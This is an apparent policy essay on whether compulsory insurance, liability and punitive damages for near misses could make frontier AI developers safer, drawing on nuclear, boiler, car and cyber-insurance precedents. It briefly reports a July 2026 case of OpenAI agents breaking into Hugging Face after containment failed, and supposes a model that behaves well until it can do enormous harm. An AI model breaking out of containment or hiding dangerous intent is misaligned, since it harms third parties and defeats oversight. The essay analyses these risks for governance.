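Trout's framework is the most detailed attempt to predict which of these effects would dominate. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI products, so he has a professional interest in the answer. Two research organisations, not his employer, funded the work.

Trout starts from an ideal world in which firms are rational, well informed and able to pay for all the harm they do. Liability alone would make them take the right amount of care, and insurance could only add moral hazard. Insurers can reduce harm overall only if something distorts a firm's decisions and the insurer is better placed to correct it. He thinks insurers can help most with large, rare accidents that hurt third parties. When products fail in small ways, customers complain or leave, so firms already have some incentive to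 prevent those failures.

Trout treated judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the central problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). To his surprise, he no longer thinks it is the main distortion. He asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could have paid easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money after a disaster, which is hard to predict.

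Trout's test shows that a $20 billion policy would add little to what a very rich company already has at stake. But a company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to pay $500 billion, so even the richest companies may be judgment-proof for the disasters that worry people most. Benjamin Friedman, writing on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), lists judgment-proofness first among three causes of underinvestment in safety, ahead of the race between developers and the slow pace of regulation.

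His better argument is that the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If the developer in the example had that much to lose, halving a 1% annual chance of ruin would be worth $1.5 billion a year to its owners, so it would take the precaution without insurance. If companies this valuable still neglect catastrophic risks, the reason must be something other than a lack of assets.

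Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so a developer gains by fixing the problem. But they can't see a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a company that spends a year reducing that chance may fall behind its rivals. A start-up that is losing billions of dollars may think falling behind is much more likely to put it out of business than a huge lawsuit. Trout offers suggestive evidence that developers neglect these risks, including reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority.

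A fair premium wouldn't end the race between developers. As Trout points out, a developer that can already pay for the harm faces the same trade-off with or without insurance, because it bears the expected loss either way. Any improvement would have to come from the insurer's other tools, especially minimum standards. An insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which of them wins, so it can hold them all to the same standard.

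A developer pays the full cost of a new safety technique, but its rivals can often copy it for free, so each developer does too little safety research. An insurer that covers the whole industry has more reason to fund this research, because it saves money whenever any of its clients has fewer accidents. But Trout doubts that insurers would fund entirely new ways of building AI, since these might not make the systems they already cover any safer.

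Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and an AI disaster could do the same to companies that had no part in it. Each developer would bear only part of that damage, so each takes too little care. Better intentions wouldn't fully solve this, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous kind of model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. A shared insurer could help by pooling what the developers know and letting them check one another.

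Trout also expects AI developers to be overconfident. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Overconfident people also tend to buy too little insurance, which gives Trout another reason to make it compulsory. He is less sure about "charity hazard", in which a firm takes less care because it expects the government to clean up after it or bail it out. Governments increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security, which makes a rescue more likely. But a disaster might equally lead to a harsh crackdown, and developers who expect that have less reason to count on help.

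According to Trout, whether insurers take this opportunity depends on the policyholders, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into a few large clients than into thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. This should help with frontier AI, which has only a few developers. But insurers often leave a market when they face a new and potentially ruinous risk. Competition between insurers can encourage better monitoring, but it can also lead them to underprice policies to win business. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that steers the main developers towards a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual one.

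The framework usefully shows where insurance could help and where it would only add cost, but it is entirely qualitative. Trout doesn't estimate the size of any distortion or how much of it an insurer could remove, so the claim that insurance would do more good than harm rests on his judgment. He also doesn't compare insurance in depth with licensing, although a government reviewer could also hold rival developers to a common standard. His conclusions don't simply follow his employer's interests, since he sees little case for compulsory cover of everyday product failures, which are what the new AI insurance start-ups mostly cover.

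### Insurance depends on liability

A liability insurer charges for the damages it expects to pay, so the premium reflects harm only to the extent that courts hold companies liable for it. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), prepared for California's governor, suggested that encouraging insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on society. In comments on the draft, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) replied that insurance probably won't do this unless the companies face liability. A company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover, and forcing it to buy some doesn't solve the problem, because the price would no longer reflect the risk.

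Suppose the courts held the developer in the earlier example responsible for only one disaster in five. The premium for $300 billion of cover would fall from $3 billion to $0.6 billion. Taking the precaution would then reduce the premium by only $0.3 billion, so the developer would comply with the insurance law but still not take the precaution.

Weil and Arnold write that liability could fall short because of gaps in existing law, weak enforcement, federal law that overrides state law, or "safe harbours", which protect a company from lawsuits if it follows certain rules. Senator Cunningham's Illinois bill would have created such a safe harbour. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable when harm comes from many AI agents interacting, because it would be so hard to trace the cause to any one agent.

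A legislature could deal with much of this by specifying in the insurance law when the insurer must pay, regardless of fault. Workers' compensation does this for injuries at work. But such a law creates a new form of strict liability as well as a duty to insure, and legislators would have to defend it as such. Insurers also need the law to stay fairly stable, because they have to set a price before any accident and can't do so confidently without knowing what the courts will count as the developer's fault.

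### Punitive damages for near misses

Even strict liability with compulsory insurance has no effect on losses beyond what the developer and its insurer can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for such risks when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, and set them high enough to make the developer bear the risk it imposed on everyone else.

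Suppose a developer's weak containment creates a 0.01% chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but no court could collect $10 trillion. The same weakness also creates a 10% chance each year of a small escape that does $100 million of damage. Ordinary damages for the escape would cost the developer an average of $10 million a year. If each escape also brought $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay another $1 billion a year, which would give it a strong reason to fix the weakness before anything happened.

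The idea is attractive in cases like that of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil argues that the incident involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, the same failures that the worst scenarios would involve. Ordinary damages would cover only what the break-in cost its victims. To set punitive damages, however, a court would have to estimate how likely such failures are to end in catastrophe, and nobody has data that would settle whether the probability is 0.01% or 0.001%. The higher estimate would produce an award ten times as large.

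The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the yearly chance of a small escape were 1% instead of 10%, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion, twice the assets of the developer in the example, and the judgment-proof problem would return. If a risk gives no warning, as with a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, there is no case in which to award the damages. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with such risks.

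Developers might also respond by hiding small incidents, or by preventing the particular accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. The new state rules on reporting incidents would make hiding them riskier. Courts could reduce the second problem by awarding higher damages when the precautions that prevent the small accident would also prevent the catastrophe, but deciding when this is true is another difficult technical judgment.

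American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. In the example they are 100 times as large. In a separate commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing tort law falls short on very large harms but says that modest changes to legal doctrine could fix this, although allowing a 100-to-1 award would be more than a modest change.

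By February 2026, Weil was combining punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk he gave (Harvard College, 2026). The combination makes sense in theory, because an insurer that expected to pay punitive damages would include them in the premium, and the developer would pay for catastrophic risk every year. But California and New York don't allow insurers to cover punitive damages, on the grounds that the wrongdoer should pay them personally. Unless those states made an exception, the developer would have to pay the awards from its own assets, and insurers wouldn't include them in the premium.

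## Have insurers made other dangerous industries safer?

Insurers have a mixed record of making dangerous technologies safer. They inspected steam boilers, paid for an early laboratory that tested electrical goods, and lobbied for airbags in cars. But they sold cyber insurance for two decades without making their clients' computers much more secure. In nearly every case, something else changed at the same time, usually government rules, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement the insurers caused.

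### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for compulsory AI insurance, because one accident could cost more than any single firm or insurer can pay. In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but most utilities refused because they couldn't find affordable cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which aimed to guarantee money for victims and remove the threat of enormous claims that kept companies out (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Insurers could offer $60 million of cover, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

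In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with money from the industry. Since then, the owner of every large reactor has had to pay a "retrospective premium" if an accident at any of them costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance will pay. The total available from these premiums and ordinary insurance grew as more reactors opened. By November 1982 it exceeded $560 million, and the government's obligation for large reactors effectively ended.

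The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and 95 reactors take part in the shared layer. Suppose an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. They can owe at most about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to $16.3 billion. Victims might wait years for some of it, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. If the damage exceeded $16.3 billion, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

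The act also simplifies lawsuits. The reactor's owner is responsible for damage to the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and after a severe release of radiation it must give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was careless.

The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of coverage. No accident has yet required the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how well they would work.

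### Did the nuclear insurers improve safety?

A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies for American reactors. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, a 1980 symposium paper, describes how inspectors also looked at workers' routine radiation exposure because the pool expected more claims over it. Trout cites evidence that the pool's ratings of plants correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, which suggests that the inspectors can tell better plants from worse ones.

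The surcharge itself probably does little to improve safety. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, while a large reactor's electricity sells for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so doubling the premium would hardly affect the owner's profits. The retrospective premiums give every owner a reason to worry about other owners' plants, but only a weak incentive to look after its own, since it would owe the same amount per reactor wherever the accident happened.

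The owners acted on that worry after Three Mile Island, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants and spreads good practice, and it has some power over utilities that ignore it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which the institute took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Some of that power comes from insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up each site. Only one mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this cover, and its members must belong to the institute.

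American nuclear reactors have become much safer, with serious incidents falling by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules over the same period, and the owners had seen that a single accident could destroy a reactor and leave a cleanup bill of nearly $1 billion. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) treats the whole system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. There is no comparison group of American reactors that operated without the insurers, so the insurers' separate contribution is unknown.

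There is better evidence that nuclear insurers understood the risk of an accident than that they reduced it. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of operation by a single reactor. The leading government study of the 1970s had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on actual incidents, produced an estimate closer to the insurers'.

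This is impressive, but some of it may be luck. Insurers add a margin when they don't know the odds, so a high premium can reflect uncertainty as well as knowledge of the risk. The estimate also became outdated. With 95 reactors running, one serious accident per 400 reactor-years would mean one roughly every four years, but no American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

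Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say the cap spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion, although the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of just over $90 billion in damage to the public. The American limit for a similar three-reactor accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the act assures victims of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not, and that it has cost taxpayers very little. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, proposes leaving both insurance and safety to the market, without government incentives.

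The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely a disaster is. Suppose an accident at one reactor did $200 billion of damage, about $184 billion more than the cap. If the chance of that were one in a million per year, the uncovered damage would average $180,000 a year, a small fraction of the premium. If it were one in 10,000, the average would be $18 million, or about 17 times the premium. Economists also disagree about what to count. Horst's dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, models regulators, operators, insurers and consumers together and aims to correct earlier definitions and estimates of the subsidy.

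Even with the cap, victims can sometimes recover more under the act than through an ordinary lawsuit. If a utility with $5 billion in assets caused that accident, victims who sued it without the act could recover at most $5 billion plus whatever insurance it had chosen to buy. Under the act, they could collect $16.3 billion, because every other owner would have to contribute. But the utility that caused the accident would keep most of its assets, so it has less reason to be careful.

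### Fire, boilers and electrical goods

In the older cases, people mostly bought insurance by choice, and most of it paid for damage to their own property. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, fire insurers encouraged owners to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Preventing a fire in one house also protects the houses around it, a benefit that the owner has little reason to consider but that matters to an insurer covering the whole street.

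Competition could undermine insurers' safety standards. In 1781 Philadelphia's first fire insurer stopped covering houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival company that would insure their houses.

Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1865, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* blew up, killing more than 1,100 people. The following year, a group in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers looked for corrosion, bad valves and other faults, and the company could refuse to cover a boiler until the owner repaired it. This approach suited boilers well because a trained inspector could find many of the faults before they caused a fatal accident.

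Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but it is unclear how much insurers contributed. Careful owners were probably more willing to allow inspections, so insured boilers would have looked safer even if insurance had no effect. Massachusetts also made boiler rules compulsory after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and engineers published a national code a decade later. Many states now accept inspections by insurers' engineers in place of state inspections.

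Electricity brought a new fire risk in the 1880s and 1890s. Insurers sent an engineer named William Merrill to inspect wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and the next year he opened a small testing laboratory there with their money. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, tested product samples against a written standard and listed those that passed. Insurers and local building codes then favoured listed products, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their goods. No single insurer would have gained much by paying for this alone, since its competitors would have benefited just as much from safer wiring.

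### Cars

Massachusetts introduced compulsory car insurance in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. The best statistical evidence on compulsory insurance comes from cars, because states adopted it at different times and deaths are easy to count. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that more insurance led to more traffic deaths, as one would expect if insured drivers take less care.

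They also found that "no-fault" laws, which limit lawsuits between drivers and have each driver's own insurer pay, raised deaths by about 6%. But RAND researchers who reviewed the wider literature in 2010 found no conclusive evidence that no-fault laws increased accidents. These studies have to separate an insurance law's effect from everything else that changed in a state around the same time, and small differences in method can change the result. Even so, the evidence from car insurance does not prove that compulsory liability cover makes people more careful.

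Insurers may improve safety by monitoring customers more closely. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the same offer might do less for reckless drivers, who have more to lose by accepting it.

Insurers had more success making cars safer than changing how people drive. In 1959 three associations of insurers, representing about 80% of the market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute crashes new cars in a laboratory and publishes the results, so a manufacturer whose car does badly may lose sales. Insurers also campaigned for airbags. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, State Farm, a large car insurer, sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

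American deaths per mile driven fell by about 90% over the twentieth century, and Trout lists the insurers' work among the causes. Better roads, seat belts, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also contributed. It is quite possible that compulsory insurance made individual drivers slightly worse while the insurers' collective spending made crashes much easier to survive. Compulsory insurance for AI could make developers slightly less careful, with no such gain in safety, if insurers collected premiums without also paying for safety work.

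### Computer security

Cyber insurance is the precedent that should worry supporters of AI insurance most. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their data was stolen. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. By 2012 the US government hoped that this market would do what regulators couldn't, because insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, update their requirements every year, and offer discounts to companies that complied.

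*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance did not make companies more secure. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and it soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods in response to new defences. Insurers assessed clients mainly through long questionnaires, which could miss weaknesses. For example, a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while some old accounts still had none. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security usually got no discount.

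More thorough checks would have cost money and annoyed clients, who could go to a competitor. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers' lawyers kept damaging findings off the record, which sometimes stopped the insurers themselves from learning which safeguards had failed. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

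Yet the insurers made money. Claims came to only 32.4% of American cyber premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost about $10 billion worldwide. Trout takes the profits as evidence that insurers priced the overall risk well, although they also excluded or limited cover for many catastrophes. The profits don't refute Schwarcz and Wolff's point, because an insurer can predict the average loss for a hospital of a certain size without knowing or caring which hospitals are secure.

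The record has improved somewhat. Trout notes in his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and generally insist on certain controls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. That is a real achievement, but a modest one after so long, because multi-factor authentication is a minimum requirement. Schwarcz and Wolff also can't show what security would have been like without insurance, and attacks might have grown even faster. Their evidence is stronger on how insurers behaved than on the net effect.

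### What counts as making an industry safer?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argued that insurance is a form of regulation, and often a better one than the government's. A review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, highlights two reasons: insurers are experts at collecting and sorting information about risk, and competition gives them a motive to reduce risk that officials lack.

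Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this confuses regulation with damage control. Suppose an industry has 10 accidents a year without insurance. Insurance makes firms careless, which would raise the number to 14, but insurers' inspections bring it down to 11. The inspections prevent three accidents, but there is still one more than there would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think most of what insurers do is damage control of this kind. Going further often isn't profitable for an insurer, because once it has made a client safer, a competitor can offer that client a lower premium.

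Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm overall, and they agree surprisingly well on when. Trout reports that even the sceptics think specialist insurers and mutuals can do it. The two sides still disagree about how common this is, which a list of examples can't settle.

A few studies make the comparison missing from the famous cases, and their results favour compulsory insurance. Haitao Yin and colleagues (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, whose owners must be able to pay for a cleanup. When one state closed its public compensation fund, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurance therefore did better than a public fund that did not charge according to risk, which is an easier test than doing better than no insurance.

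Judson Boomhower (2019) examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a financial guarantee against environmental damage. Some small producers, many with poor environmental records, left the business, and pollution outcomes improved. Part of the benefit came from driving firms out. That is good if those firms were the dangerous ones, but it would do more harm in an industry where small firms produce new ideas.

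### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Where insurers made an industry safer, they could see the hazard for themselves, and they lost money when people got hurt, whether or not a lawyer could prove fault. They also shared the cost of research or inspection, and no intelligent opponent was working around the precautions.

| | Can insurers see the hazard? | Do their losses follow the harm? | Do they act together? | Does an attacker adapt? |
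|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Yes, through inspections | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | Yes | Rarely |
| Boilers and wiring | Yes | Yes, for the owner's property | On testing | No |
| Cars | Partly | Fairly well | On crash tests and lobbying | No |
| Computer security | Poorly, though scanning helps | Often not | Little | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Only if courts find developers liable | Possible | Sometimes |

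There are only a few frontier AI developers, which seems an advantage over computer security, where insurers had to assess thousands of different corporate networks. Trout also points out that testing an AI system for weaknesses is far cheaper than testing a reactor. An insurer can attack a model thousands of times in an afternoon, but it can't melt down a reactor as a test. The insurer would learn less from such attacks about how a developer guards its models or supervises its staff, and to assess those it would need the kind of access that the nuclear pool has.

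Liability law is less favourable for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor's owner must pay for a severe accident whether or not it was careless, while someone harmed by a frontier model usually has to prove negligence. Legislators could impose strict liability for the largest harms. Insurers may also have trouble learning about failures, since the lawyers who kept this information from cyber insurers would have the same motive in AI. Legislators could require more incident reporting, which Schwarcz and Wolff want whatever happens with insurance, and the new state laws already require some reporting of the most serious incidents.

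Only some AI harms involve attackers. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank will adapt to its safeguards, just as hackers adapted to firewalls. A model that damages a company's records by mistake is more like a faulty boiler, except that an inspector knows much less about what to look for in a model. Schwarcz and Wolff note that there is little agreement on which precautions make AI safe, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

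Speed may be the hardest condition to meet. Boilers and reactors changed slowly enough for inspectors to learn from old ones and apply the lessons to new ones. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to check that clients' safeguards existed, according to Allen. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so an insurer would have to learn mainly from near misses and tests. Nuclear insurers could learn slowly because federal regulators reviewed and licensed every reactor before it started up.

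## Can insurers carry the risk of frontier AI, and how would a requirement be written?

Insurers can carry some of the risk of frontier AI, but they sell far less cover than a demanding rule would require. In the earlier example, insurance changed the developer's behaviour only when the policy exceeded $150 billion. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that Allen cites. A workable requirement must be small enough that insurers will sell the cover, since otherwise it would act as a ban, but large enough to matter to the richest developers.

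### The market in late 2026

Many businesses that use AI have insurance policies that don't mention it. If an AI agent causes a loss, nobody knows whether the insurer must pay until someone makes a claim. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they have mostly charged nothing for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, led a July 2026 report on the problem, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the report's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC sells such policies, although the report's 37 co-authors also included people from conventional insurers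 such as QBE and Generali.

Insurers have started to remove "silent" cover, where a policy covers AI only because it doesn't exclude it. In 2026 more than 60 American insurance groups asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to Allen. Most groups used standard clauses that became available in January. W.R. Berkley wrote a broader clause, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover under that clause because the other side's lawyer alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so.

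The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, published a table of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 were covered, 9 had limited cover and 90 had none. This count overstates the gap because it includes combinations no one would expect to be covered, such as a stolen patent under an employment policy. Product and general liability policies still offered cover for injuries and physical damage caused by faulty AI, which are among the harms that matter most to the public.

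There is a small specialist market for explicit AI cover. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered policies that pay if an AI system makes more errors than the insurer and customer agreed on. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, but requires the customer to meet AIUC's own safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

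These policies are mostly for businesses that use AI. The companies that build frontier models have a harder time getting insured, and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for them. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, although EconoFact says it is unclear exactly how much the company will pay directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a "captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses to insure itself. A captive holds its parent's money, so it gives victims nothing extra unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers.

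Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The contract can't bind people who never signed it, so the cap gives a developer little protection against claims for third-party harm. But if victims sue a hospital or bank that uses the model, the cap may leave that customer to pay the damages.

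The victims' own insurance may not help either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether a typical cyber policy would cover the loss. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most policies require either an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code deployed by a human attacker. An agent acting on its own during a test doesn't clearly fit either description.

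Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies pay some claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but frontier developers are harder to insure. Even *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author wants to build this market, treats policy limits in the billions as something the industry could reach by 2030 if it coordinates well.

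### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Car insurers set prices using records of many thousands of crashes, but insurers of frontier models have no comparable records. The Geneva Association judged generative AI by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI met only one, had significant problems with five, and failed three, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to know what its customer is doing.

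Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover, and the insurer estimates a 1-in-200 chance each year of a claim that uses all of it. The expected cost is $1 billion ÷ 200, or $5 million a year. The insurer also has to pay its staff, reward the investors whose money is at risk, and allow for the chance that its estimate is wrong, so suppose it charges $20 million a year. The table shows what happens if the estimate is right, ten times too high, or ten times too low.

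| True yearly chance of a full loss | Expected claims per year | Average yearly result before expenses | Chance of no claim in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.5 million | $19.5 million gain | 99.5% |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | $15 million gain | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | $50 million | $30 million loss | 60% |

If the annual chance of a claim is really 1 in 20, the insurer is charging less than half of what it will pay in claims on average, yet it has a 60% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim. If the chance is really 1 in 2,000, the developer is paying 40 times the expected loss and might give up a useful project because of it. Experience would correct either mistake very slowly. Ten years without a claim are only about 1.6 times as likely at 1 in 200 as at 1 in 20, and it would take about 50 such years for that ratio to reach ten.

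The insurer must also be able to pay the claim. Collecting $1 billion from annual premiums of $20 million would take 50 years, so the insurer relies on capital that also supports its other policies. This works as long as the losses rarely happen together. Suppose five developers each buy the same policy and the insurer has $1 billion available. If their risks are independent, the insurer runs out of money only when at least two of them have a disaster in the same year, a chance of about 1 in 4,000. If all five share a flaw that would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 1-in-200 chance each year of owing $5 billion. The expected claims are $25 million a year in both cases, but the insurer is 20 times as likely to fail in the second.

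The same problem arises among the customers of a single developer. Thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms may use one model, so one defect could cause losses at all of them. Kalinich thinks insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. These linked losses may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of past claims, because more data wouldn't make them independent.

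Weil replies that insurers have never waited for perfect data. They covered satellite launches before there was a record of failures, and in 1957 they priced policies for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. These examples show that insurers will accept an unfamiliar risk, but not that they will cover much of it. The first nuclear policies were so small that the government had to promise far more coverage.

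An insurer can replace some of the missing history with tests of the model, but only if it has access. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions, along with public tests that had become too easy, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A law requiring insurance could address the lack of access by giving insurers the right to test the restricted models of developers they cover.

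Insurers can also estimate losses from imagined disasters. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US Treasury to copy an exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers must calculate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Nearly every insurer above a minimum size has to take part, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In an AI version, insurers could calculate what they would owe if a model disabled several hospital networks for a week.

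This would be inexpensive and useful, especially for finding losses that many insurers share. Insurers could use the scenario to estimate how large a loss might be, but to set a price they would still have to guess whether its yearly chance was 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than most terrorist attacks.

### Losses larger than private insurers can pay

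The insurable layer is the range of losses that private capital can pay for. Its upper limit is uncertain, but Trout's figure of about $20 billion for one company is generous compared with OpenAI's $300 million. According to PYMNTS, the AIUC report estimates that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion of direct damage. A $20 billion policy would cover a fifth of that, and about a sixth of the roughly $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. The estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 in the United States is 800 times the policy's limit.

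Insurers can't cover tail risk (very unlikely but very large losses) just by charging more, because an insurer can also be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes). Weil therefore leaves this risk to other rules.

He still expects insurance to reduce tail risk indirectly, because the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. Better protection against theft of a model would reduce ordinary claims and make it harder for terrorists to obtain the model. I think he is right about security and containment but less so about some kinds of misuse. If a model's main danger is that it could help someone build a biological weapon, there may be few smaller losses for an insurer to price.

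### Who should have to buy insurance?

A broad, shallow requirement would make every business that sells or uses high-risk AI buy a small policy, much as drivers must buy car insurance. A narrow, deep one would make a few frontier developers buy very large policies. If 10,000 businesses each had $2 million of cover, the total would be $20 billion, but the victims of a disaster could claim only on the policies of the businesses responsible, which might mean $2 million. If five developers each had $20 billion of cover, the victims of a disaster caused by any one of them could claim up to $20 billion.

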